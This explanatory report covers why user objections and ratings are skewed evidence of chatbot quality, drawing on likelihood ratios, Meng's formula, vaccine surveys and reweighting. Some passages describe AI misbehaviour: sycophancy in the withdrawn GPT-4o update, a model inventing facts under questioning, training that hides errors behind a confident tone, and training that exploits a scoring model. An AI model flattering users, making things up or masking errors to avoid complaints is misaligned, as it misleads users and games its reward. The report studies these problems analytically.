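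Barnett and Li explain the difference by treating opinions as a sample. An opinion counts only if it was selected in a way that made it no more likely to disagree with yours than the opinion of a random, equally reliable person. Actual disagreement can fail this test. In one of their cases, a million people who are right 90 per cent of the time answer a question on a maths test that has two possible answers. You ask the teacher whether anyone disagreed with you, and she gives you a list of 100 people who did. About 100,000 people chose the other answer if you are right, and about 900,000 did if you are wrong. She could have filled the list either way, so it should not worry you.

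If you instead ask the person in the next seat, they will disagree with you 10 per cent of the time if you are right and 90 per cent of the time if you are wrong, so a disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of your being wrong. Your initial odds were 9 to 1 in favour of your own answer, so a disagreement leaves you at even odds.

Pooled objections resemble the teacher's list of 100 dissenters because both leave out everyone who agrees. But no one decides how many users will object, whereas the teacher chose when to stop her list. If she had said that those 100 were the only dissenters in the room, you could be almost certain that you were right. The number of objections can be informative in the same way if the developer knows roughly what share of dissenters speak up.

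The sampling view also helps to tell silent users apart, which transcripts rarely do. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a model to label 368,644 replies to checkable claims and recommendations in two collections of conversations. In 28.7 per cent, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The rest are labelled "accepting", which means only that the user went on without a visible check or challenge.

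Some of these users disagree but say nothing. A developer who learned of their disagreement from a random sample should count it the same as a spoken objection. Others do not know whether the answer is right. They might reject it if they read the embassy's page, but then the relevant evidence would be the page's contents, which the developer can read without them.

Even users who agree may add little evidence. Barnett and Li point out that a large sample deserves its full weight only if its members formed their opinions independently. A traveller who believes the three-month rule because the chatbot stated it is only repeating the chatbot. Only those who already knew the rule, or checked it elsewhere, provide separate support.

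### How often objections are right

In individual cases, users have both caught real errors and objected to correct answers. In the fact-check of 50 conversations, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 12 replies contained factual claims and nine of those had at least one error. One user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the AI until it made something up. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda.

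Estimating *h* and *g* requires judging the answers as well as the reactions. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, did this for 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the AI had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. One model labelled whether the user's next message pushed back, and a model also judged whether the AI's position was correct. For challenges, Huang repeated the comparison on a smaller sample with correctness labels from Claude Opus 5.5.

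Experiments on advice give a second estimate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pools ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. People's own judgment conflicted with correct advice in 21 per cent of all cases, and they kept to their judgment in about two-thirds of those. Their judgment conflicted with wrong advice in 13 per cent of all cases, and they kept to it in four-fifths of those. In the table, this persistent disagreement counts as an objection.

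| | Objected when AI wrong | Objected when AI right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, AI challenged the user | 23.8% | 19.3% | 1.2 |
| Same, with Opus labels | 26.6% | 13.8% | 1.9 |
| Huang, AI endorsed the user | 12.2% | 7.2% | 1.7 |
| Berger and colleagues | about 45% | about 18% | 2.5 |

All four ratios are well below the fivefold figure in the worked example. For challenges, Huang's main estimates are imprecise enough that the true ratio could be 1. Users were more likely to dispute a correct challenge (19.3 per cent) than an incorrect endorsement (12.2 per cent). They seem to have objected more to being contradicted than to being misinformed, so a model that learned to correct its users more often could receive more objections while making fewer errors.

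Some features of Huang's method probably make users look less discerning than they are. The two models that judged correctness agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.52), and random labelling mistakes make right and wrong answers look more alike, which pulls the ratio towards 1. AI judges may also miss errors that users catch. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers and asked a model to choose between a reply that had fixed the error and one that had not. The model chose correctly 88 per cent of the time when it had been able to fix the error unaided, but 72 per cent when it had needed a simulated user's feedback. If Huang's judges share this weakness, some users counted as disputing correct answers were right.

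Neither study measures the objections that reach a developer's log. Huang included only people who sent another message, and the participants in Berger and colleagues' datasets had to give a decision every time. Thumbs-down clicks come from a much smaller group, who may be better informed or more irritable than other users.

A developer could estimate *h* and *g* by showing simulated users as many right and wrong answers as it likes, but it would then trust real objections too much. When Huang had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna play the user in the same conversations, the model pushed back against 49 per cent of incorrect challenges and 21 per cent of correct ones, a ratio of 2.3. For endorsements the figures were 58 and 16 per cent, a ratio of 3.6. These ratios are about twice those of the real users, and the model sometimes corrected the very claim it was supposed to be defending.

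Many complaints are not about errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to judge whether negative feedback from real conversations should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model judged that it should in 47.9 per cent of cases, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1 per cent of a sample of its judgements. Much of the other feedback reflected personal preference, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan. Counting such requests as objections makes an objection weaker evidence of an error. If an extra 1 per cent of users make them whether or not the answer is right, *h* rises from 1 to 2 per cent and *g* from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, and the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 1.7.

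The share of objections that are right depends on the AI's error rate as well as on the users. In Berger and colleagues' data, 23 per cent of the AI's advice was wrong, and people who persisted in disagreeing with it were right about 43 per cent of the time. These figures imply that people were about 2.5 times as likely to persist when the advice was wrong as when it was right. If that ratio stayed the same but the AI was wrong only 2 per cent of the time, about 5 per cent of their objections would be right, even though the users would be just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

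## How skewed objections distort totals and rankings

A developer with limited time must decide which errors to fix first, and an obvious method is to count the objections on each topic. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers about travel documents and 10,000 about programming. Few users know visa rules, but most notice when code won't run. Assume for simplicity that nobody disputes a right answer.

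| | A: travel documents | B: programming |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong answers | 2,000 | 500 |
| Wrong answers that users dispute (*h*) | 2% | 20% |
| Objections | 40 | 100 |

By number of objections, programming needs repair first, although the chatbot makes four times as many errors about travel documents. This happens because users are ten times as likely to dispute a wrong answer about programming. A count of objections puts two topics in the wrong order whenever the topic with fewer errors has a larger share of them disputed, and those shares differ by a larger factor than the error counts do.

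The developer may never discover the mistake, because the fix will look successful. Fixing every programming error would cut objections by 71 per cent, from 140 to 40, but wrong answers by only 20 per cent, from 2,500 to 2,000. Fixing every error about travel documents would cut objections by only 29 per cent, but wrong answers by 80 per cent. A manager who judged two teams by objections would reward the one that had fixed fewer errors. The programming errors may also do less harm, since a user whose code fails can try again, while a user who believes a false visa rule may not learn that it is false until they reach the airport.

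### The error in a volunteered average

Skewed feedback also distorts totals, such as the share of users who are satisfied. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error. If some members of a population respond and others do not, the average of the responses differs from the true average by

error = *d* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population that responds, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the quantity being measured, or how much it varies between people. Meng calls *d* the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether people respond and the value they would report. In a random sample it is close to zero.

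The formula holds for any set of responses, however they arose, because it only rearranges the definition of an average. The error equals the covariance between responding and the value, divided by *f*. That covariance is the correlation between the two multiplied by their standard deviations. Responding is a yes-or-no variable, so its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing this by *f* gives the formula's square root, √((1 − *f*)/*f*).

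Suppose people hold a million conversations with a chatbot and are satisfied with 80 per cent of them. They rate 1 per cent, and the correlation between rating a conversation and being satisfied with it is −0.05. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no quantity with an average of 0.8 is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so

error = −0.05 × √(0.99 / 0.01) × 0.4 ≈ −0.20

The ratings will show about 60 per cent satisfaction instead of 80.

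Here, a correlation of just −0.05 means that dissatisfied users are about 2.7 times as likely to respond as satisfied users. Of the 10,000 ratings, about 6,000 are positive and 4,000 negative. The positive ratings come from 800,000 satisfactory conversations, a response rate of 0.75 per cent, and the negative ones from 200,000 unsatisfactory conversations, a rate of 2 per cent. The correlation cannot be large when so few people respond. By the limits Meng gives for yes-or-no data, it would reach only −0.20 even if every rating came from a dissatisfied user.

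The gap in response rates between dissatisfied and satisfied users may be wider in practice. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed product in which 34 per cent of the feedback was positive, while a corrected estimate put satisfactory interactions at 83 per cent. If both figures are right, dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The 83 per cent depends on a statistical correction, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. Morandi and Viswanathan warn that such feedback leads engineers to focus on extreme cases rather than typical use.

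Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen responses that would be equally accurate:

effective sample size ≈ (*f* / (1 − *f*)) / *d*²

In the example, the effective sample size is (0.01 / 0.99) / 0.0025, or about 4, so the 10,000 ratings are about as informative as four conversations picked at random. This is true even if no user rated more than once, so the loss is separate from the fall in the effective number of people when a few heavy users dominate.

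A standard margin of error would hide the problem. For 10,000 ratings it is about 1 percentage point, so the developer would report satisfaction between 59 and 61 per cent and be 20 points off. If both groups became twice as likely to respond, the developer would have 20,000 ratings, but the average would still be 60 per cent and the margin would shrink to 0.7 points. (In the formula, the correlation would strengthen to about −0.07 and cancel the benefit of the larger *f*.) Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review that restates the formula, describes the correlation as the only one of its three terms that an analyst can control. A chatbot developer can also get more people to respond, for example with a larger button, but that reduces the error only if it narrows the gap in response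 rates between satisfied and dissatisfied users.

The developer cannot calculate the correlation from the ratings alone, because they come only from users who responded. The calculation also needs an outside source of the truth, such as an election result. Meng compared a large survey with the result of the 2016 US presidential election and found a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 per cent of eligible voters, would still be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

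The formula also assumes that people correctly report whether they are satisfied. A developer who read 40 per cent thumbs-down as 40 per cent wrong answers would make a second mistake, which the formula does not cover, by treating dissatisfaction as proof of a wrong answer.

### Vaccine surveys in 2021

Meng's formula is true by algebra, but a survey can show whether the correlation is large enough to matter in practice, if the right answer is known. For COVID-19 vaccination it was known, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose.

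| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

A 17-point error in a survey as large as Delphi–Facebook requires a correlation of only about 0.01. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April, its 250,000 weekly responses were less accurate than a random sample of ten would have been. Axios–Ipsos, the smallest survey, was the most accurate. Its pollster recruited a panel by post from a random sample of addresses and gave internet access to members who had none. The survey's margins of error were wide, but they included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

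The CDC's count was imperfect, but even if it was off by 5 per cent, the Delphi–Facebook error would still have been large, somewhere from 14 to 20 points. A small sample does not guarantee accuracy either. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure.

The two large surveys also ranked the states badly in March 2021. Bradley and colleagues measured agreement with the CDC's ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and the surveys scored 0.31 and 0.26. At that level, a survey puts two randomly chosen states in the right order about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Harvard University's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) quotes a warning that officials who relied on these surveys "might be pouring literally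 billions of dollars into the wrong communities."

By May the scores had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, although the surveys overestimated state vaccination rates by at least as much as before. A ranking can be fairly good even when every figure in it is too high, as long as the errors are similar in size. It becomes unreliable when the errors differ between items, as they do for travel documents and programming. Before trusting a ranking based on objections, a developer needs to know whether objection rates are similar across topics, but not their exact level.

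### Trends that the model did not cause

A developer might accept that the number of objections is a poor guide to the number of errors and still hope that a rise or fall means something. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, the expected number of objections is

objections = answers × (*e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *g*)

The developer wants to know whether *e* has changed, but a change in any of the other quantities will also move the total. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a month, and an update reduces the share of wrong answers from 5 to 4 per cent. In the same month, a widely reported court case over an AI's false claims makes users warier, and *h* rises from 1 to 2 per cent. Ignoring objections to right answers, the total rises by 60 per cent, from 500 to 800, even though errors have fallen by 20 per cent.

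Ratings can misstate the size of an improvement even if users' habits stay the same. If dissatisfied users are always 2.7 times as likely to respond and true satisfaction rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the ratings rise from 60 to 77 per cent. The developer sees an improvement of 17 points instead of 10. The extra 7 points appear because the error in the ratings shrinks from 20 points to 13.

Similarly, both large vaccine surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was rising, although the organisers of Delphi–Facebook had recommended their survey for comparisons over time. Bradley and colleagues point out that the error could have grown even if nobody's willingness to respond changed. If vaccinated people are always twice as likely as others to answer, a survey will show 18 per cent vaccinated when the true figure is 10 per cent, an error of 8 points. When the true figure reaches 50 per cent,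 the survey will show 67 per cent, and the error will have grown to 17 points.

Changes in the mix of users or topics can be harder to rule out. Sharma and colleagues faced this difficulty when they found that conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or decisions had become more common among those that users rated. They used rated conversations to look back a year because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a shorter time. The six subjects with the most risk became more common during the year, which would have raised the overall rate even if the rate within each subject had stayed the same. But the risk also rose within those subjects, so the change in topics was not the whole explanation.

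That comparison is worth making whenever a total changes, but it controls only for topic. If more vulnerable people began to rate conversations about relationships, the risk within that subject would rise even if neither the model nor users in general had changed. The timing was also inconclusive. The increase was steepest around June 2025, close to the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that new models alone could not explain it.

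Morandi and Viswanathan propose separate alarms for the two kinds of change. One goes off when the mix of topics changes too much from one batch of conversations to a later one. The other goes off when the share of positive ratings within a topic changes by more than chance would explain. The first alarm uses all conversations, so it does not depend on who gives feedback. The second relies on ratings, so it could go off because different people are rating, even if quality has not changed. Morandi and Viswanathan have not yet tested either alarm on live traffic.

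### When feedback trains the model

A skewed count of objections can send engineers to the wrong topic, but they can still examine the answers before changing anything. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. If a developer uses feedback directly as the reward, the skew can change the model's answers without anyone examining them.

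Suppose the score penalises objections and nobody disputes right answers. The objection rate is then *e* × *h*, the share of answers that are wrong times the share of wrong answers that users dispute. Training can lower this rate by making errors rarer or harder to notice. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong and users dispute 2 per cent of those, 10,000 answers produce ten objections. Halving the number of errors would reduce that to five, and so would a confident tone that halved the chance of users disputing a wrong answer. Both changes improve the score equally, but only the first helps users. Training reinforces whatever draws fewer complaints, so this can happen without any intent to deceive.

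Praise can mislead training as well, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update used thumbs ratings from users as an extra reward, one of several changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI thought that user feedback had probably amplified the problem because it can favour agreeable answers, but did not say how much each change contributed.

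Before the release, some expert testers said that the new model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and in an A/B test, which compares two versions among real users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before it said this, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

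### Selection or a liking for flattery

Thumbs ratings could have favoured flattery for two reasons. Users in general may like flattering answers, in which case the preference would appear even if everyone rated. The other possibility is a selection effect, in which the people who click like flattery more than other users do, or click more often when an answer has flattered them.

A real preference for flattering answers and a skew in who rates them can add up. Suppose 1,000 users receive flattering answers and 600 are pleased, while another 1,000 receive plain answers and 500 are pleased. If everyone rated, the flattering answers would lead by 10 points. Now suppose only 2 per cent of the users pleased by plain answers rate, compared with 4 per cent of all other users. The flattering answers receive 24 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down, or 60 per cent approval, and the plain ones receive 10 and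 20, or 33 per cent. Of this 27-point lead, 10 points come from what users like and 17 from who responds.

A real liking for flattery almost certainly contributed to the GPT-4o failure. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, on average, than other answers. The researchers asked participants for ratings, so the result does not depend on who chooses to click a button. OpenAI's A/B tests also measure how people use a model, including people who never rate it, but the company did not report those results separately from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

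The role of selection is harder to establish. In its account, OpenAI says that feedback can favour agreeable answers but does not consider which users provide it. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations received more thumbs-up than average, which is consistent either with users favouring agreeable answers or with selection in who gives feedback.

The closest thing to a comparison is *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which studied three collections in which people chose the best of two or more answers. A model graded how strongly each answer validated the user's claim. The table shows how often people preferred the more validating answer minus how often they preferred the less validating one, in percentage points.

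| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Volunteers on a public site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for validation was weak overall and often strongest where the user's claim was valid. For invalid moral claims, volunteers strongly preferred validation, while the recruited groups barely did, if at all. Selection would produce this difference, but the difference does not prove that volunteers are a different kind of person, because the three groups also saw different conversations and had different instructions. Chatbot Arena's visitors were judging answers to their own questions, and a person may want reassurance about their own quarrel but still see when a stranger is in the wrong. Crowdworkers also had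 the largest overall preference for validation, so recruiting people does not by itself remove that preference.

Not all sycophancy comes from feedback. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before any training on preferences between answers, the models already scored at least 92 per cent as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choice of earlier training data may matter more than users' preferences. Their results don't rule out the GPT-4o update as a cause of sycophancy, because OpenAI was changing a model that had already been through these stages, and users received a noticeably more sycophantic one. But the results suggest that much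 of the flattery would remain if developers removed thumbs ratings from training.

Developers can limit the damage by giving user feedback a smaller role. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta trained chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found data on users' reactions noisy even after heavy filtering, so they based their main reward on comparisons by trained annotators. They used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat only to help select training examples.

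Using trained annotators did not prevent training from going wrong. The scoring model that learned from comparisons on user traffic scored the twelfth version's answers above its predecessor's about 71 per cent of the time, well above the usual range. But in a week-long test with real users, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users used the product, was 2.9 per cent lower. The new version had also begun to overuse emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the scoring model, even though volunteers did not supply the main reward. They now treat a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

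Sharma and colleagues tested a reward with broader aims, using a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Preference models score answers during training. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out answers that undermined users' own judgment, they generated 32 answers and had the model pick the best. The share of such answers among those picked changed little when the model had more to choose from. The model did not favour them as strongly as raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably select against them either.

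For GPT-4o, the evidence supports the view that users' liking of flattery played a large role. Selection may also have contributed, but its effect has not been measured. A perfectly representative sample of users would have removed only the selection effect. If most users preferred the flattering model, a developer using that sample would have measured their preference correctly, but training on satisfaction alone would still have made the model worse. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, which do not depend on user approval. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for people interested in giving feedback, who would again be self-selected.

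## Reweighting by known traits of users and topics

A developer can give less weight to ratings from users who are known to rate answers far more often than others. Fluent users, for example, might hold 20 per cent of the conversations with a chatbot but give 70 per cent of the ratings.

| | Fluent users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Ratings | 700 | 300 |
| Positive ratings | 350 (50%) | 270 (90%) |

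The raw average is 62 per cent positive, but it mostly reflects the experience of fluent users. Reweighting counts some responses more and others less, so that the sample matches the population. Here it raises the estimate to 82 per cent.

### Three methods

In post-stratification, the developer splits all the conversations into groups, works out the share of positive ratings within each group, and averages these shares according to the groups' true sizes:

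estimate = Σ*Nⱼyⱼ* / Σ*Nⱼ*

*Nⱼ* is the number of conversations in group *j*, rated or not, and *yⱼ* is the share of the group's ratings that are positive. In the example this gives

(20,000 × 0.5 + 80,000 × 0.9) / 100,000 = 0.82

Inverse-probability weighting starts from the individual ratings. Each one counts for one divided by its chance of arriving:

estimate = (1 / *N*) × Σ(*yᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

The sum covers only the ratings users gave. In it, *yᵢ* is 1 for a positive rating and 0 for a negative one, *pᵢ* is the chance that the user would rate, and *N* is the total number of conversations. Fluent users rated 3.5 per cent of their conversations, so each of their ratings represents about 29 conversations. Other users rated 0.375 per cent, so each of theirs represents about 267. The 350 positive ratings from fluent users therefore represent 10,000 satisfactory conversations, and the 270 from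 other users represent 72,000, so the estimated share of satisfactory conversations is again 82 per cent.

With simple groups, the two methods are the same calculation. Inverse-probability weighting is more flexible because it can use a statistical model to estimate each conversation's chance of being rated from several traits at once.

Both methods struggle when there are many groups. Twenty topics, ten languages, three levels of activity and two subscription plans make 1,200 groups, more than the number of ratings in the example. Many groups would have one rating or none. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, deals with this in three steps:

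1. Split the conversations into groups using every combination of traits.
2. Fit a model that predicts satisfaction in each group by adding up separate effects for its topic, language, activity and plan.
3. Average the predictions according to the groups' true sizes, as in ordinary post-stratification.

The model in step 2 has the form

log-odds of satisfaction in group *j* = *α* + *a*(topic) + *a*(language) + *a*(activity) + *a*(plan)

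where *α* is a baseline and each *a* is the effect of one trait. The model can make a prediction for heavy users who ask about tax in Portuguese even if none of them left a rating, because it has learned from other heavy users, other questions about tax and other Portuguese speakers.

It also pulls each effect towards the average, most strongly where there is little data. In a simplified version, a group's estimate might combine its own ratings with 20 imaginary ratings at the overall average. If that average is 80 per cent positive and only half of a group's ratings are positive, the estimate is 70 per cent for a group with 10 ratings and just under 51 per cent for one with 1,000. This prevents extreme estimates for tiny groups, but it also understates the difference when a small group really is dissatisfied.

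### Satisfied users and right answers

If the people who rate are typical of their groups, 82 per cent is the right estimate of how many conversations left users satisfied. It may be a poor estimate of how many answers were right. Suppose fluent users judge their answers correctly, so that 50 per cent of those answers are right. Only 60 per cent of the other users' answers are right, but these users miss most of the errors and give 90 per cent positive ratings. The true share of right answers is

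0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58

The raw average overstates how often answers are right by 4 points, and the reweighted average overstates it by 24. Reweighting moves the estimate closer to what users believe, because it counts each rating from a user who cannot see the errors about nine times as much as a rating from a fluent user.

The raw average was close to the true figure only because two errors happened to nearly cancel. It included too many fluent users, who received worse answers, and too many mistaken approvals from everyone else. If the other users had judged their answers correctly, the true figure would have been 82 per cent and the raw average 20 points too low.

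The weights can still help measure correctness if people who can recognise errors check the answers, since weighting can make the set of answers representative but cannot correct users' mistaken ratings. If the developer's staff checked the 1,000 rated answers and found that 50 per cent were right in one group and 60 per cent in the other, the same weights would give an overall estimate of 58 per cent. This assumes that, within each group, rated answers are right as often as unrated ones.

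Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2013), in *What Are We Weighting For?*, advise economists to decide what they are trying to estimate before deciding whether to weight. In one of their examples, a US survey deliberately included extra low-income households. The estimated poverty rate for 1967 was 26 per cent without weights and 12 per cent with them, close to the official 13. The weights suited the purpose of describing the whole population, and the survey's designers had set each household's chance of selection.

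Reweighting also changed the results when Hicke and Tomlinson checked a model's labels for whether users had completed their tasks. The sample they labelled by hand did not contain the model's labels in their usual proportions. Reweighting the sample raised one researcher's estimated rate of agreement with the model from 52 to 72 per cent, and the other's from 39 to 81 per cent.

A developer who wants to know how satisfied users are should weight feedback so that it represents all users. One who wants to know which answers are better may need to give attentive users more weight, even if they are unusual. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to identify attentive users when a chatbot shows two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and asks which is better. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while casual users may pick either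 about equally often, so a developer can estimate how attentive a user is from their past choices.

This approach could misjudge an expert who rightly prefers the weaker model in their own field. Careful users may also ask different questions from other users, so their choices don't show which model is better for those users.

Reweighting cannot remove a bias that every group shares. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "Love" reactions to Meta AI's replies. The model sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users tend not to react positively to them. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward. If users in every country and on every plan dislike refusals, even a perfectly representative sample of their reactions will be biased against justified refusals.

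Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, show both the value and the limits of representative preferences. The researchers work at Prolific, which recruits paid participants for studies. They had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 language models, and used a multilevel statistical model and census data to adjust for age, ethnicity and politics.

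Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's model Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. A ranking based mainly on young volunteers would therefore be a poor guide to what older people prefer.

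Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall but ranked 13th on HELM, a set of standardised tests. Participants chose their own topics and judged style as well as substance, so the difference doesn't prove that they were misled. But they found some qualities hard to judge. They declared a tie in 10 per cent of comparisons when asked for an overall winner and in 65 per cent when asked about trust, ethics and safety, a category that included reliability.

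### The conditions for reweighting

*Selection Bias in Nonprobability Surveys*, a dissertation, gives three conditions for correcting bias in samples of volunteers: exchangeability, positivity and composition. They apply to a chatbot as follows.

- **Exchangeability:** feedback must be missing at random once the developer has taken the groups into account, so that satisfied and dissatisfied users in the same group are equally likely to respond.
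- **Positivity:** users in every group must have some chance of responding. Suppose 10 per cent of conversations take place by voice, with no rating buttons, and 80 per cent of the others are satisfactory. Overall satisfaction could then be anywhere from 72 to 82 per cent. A multilevel model would supply a single figure, but only by assuming that voice users resemble other people.
- **Composition:** the weighted sample must match the population, so the developer needs to know the groups' true sizes. If fluent users held 40 per cent of conversations in the worked example instead of 20, the estimate would be 74 per cent instead of 82.

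Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to satisfy, since dissatisfied users may respond more often in every group. When it holds, reweighting can be accurate. In a simulation by Morandi and Viswanathan where topic alone determined who responded, weighting by topic gave an estimate within 0.2 points of the true value.

A developer can find out some traits much more easily than others.

| Trait | How a developer could learn it |
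|---|---|
| Language | From the text of the conversation |
| Topic | From a model that labels each conversation |
| Country | From the internet address |
| Activity | From account records |
| Subscription plan | From billing records |
| Confidence in an answer | By asking the user |
| Knowledge of the subject | By asking, testing or guessing from the text |

The developer knows the first five traits for silent users as well as for those who respond, so it can count the users in each group. If it learns a trait only from people who answer a survey, it does not know how common that trait is among everyone else.

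Topic and type of conversation are useful for reweighting because they affect whether people leave feedback. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, give the example of copying, which developers sometimes treat as a sign of approval. People may copy a good answer to a factual question into their notes, but they rarely copy anything from a casual chat, however much they enjoyed it. A developer who ignored this difference would underrate the chatbot's performance in casual chat.

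Topic labels can be wrong, though, and weighting then corrects only part of the imbalance because some conversations are in the wrong group. Hicke and Tomlinson based their labelling instructions on earlier ones that had been tested with GPT-4. GPT-4's agreement with human judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 for a conversation's subject but only 0.57 for the user's purpose. Automatic grouping can also leave conversations out. Morandi and Viswanathan's program found no clear topic for nearly half of their conversations, and they excluded those from the analysis.

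Confidence and knowledge are harder to measure but affect whether users notice errors. A model can estimate a user's fluency from the conversation, but it may count correcting the AI as a sign of fluency, as in Potts and Sudhof's study. Users who don't correct the AI may then be rated less fluent, and giving that group more weight would make users look more satisfied than they are. To avoid this, the developer could rate fluency from only the user's first request, when there is no answer to correct yet.

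### The Xbox polls

Reweighting has worked well with some very unrepresentative samples. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used an opt-in poll on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. The poll included 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people. Men made up 93 per cent of the sample but 47 per cent of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65 per cent of the sample but 19 per cent of the electorate. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52 per cent of the votes cast for the two main candidates.

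The researchers applied MRP with eight traits: sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. The combinations made 176,256 groups, with about two respondents per group. One model predicted whether a person supported either main candidate, and another predicted whether that candidate was Obama. The researchers then averaged the predictions, weighting each group by its size in exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008.

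On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's support was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the average error was 2.5 percentage points. Even for women aged 65 and over, who are rare on a gaming platform, the method produced a plausible estimate of 49.5 per cent support for Obama, compared with 48.5 per cent in the 2012 exit poll.

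This evidence comes from a single election, and the paper appeared after the result was known, although the group sizes came from data available beforehand. Before people answered their first poll, Xbox asked which party they supported and how they had voted last time. These traits are closely related to how people vote, so respondents who shared them were probably similar to the voters they represented. Chatbot ratings lack comparable information. The nearest equivalent might be whether a user liked earlier answers, but the developer knows that only for people who have rated before.

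Reweighting can also remove false trends. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues found that events in the 2012 campaign changed who answered the polls more than they changed how people intended to vote. Chatbot ratings could also show a false swing if an update prompted more heavy users to rate. Weighting by activity would correct for the change in the mix of users, provided the heavy users who rated were still typical of heavy users.

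### When the traits are a poor match

Reweighting corrects much less bias when the available traits are only weakly related to the answers. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, compared weighting methods for the Pew Research Center, using more than 30,000 interviews with online volunteers in 2016. They checked the results against 24 questions from high-quality government surveys. The average error was 8.4 points without weights, and no method they tested reduced it below 6 points.

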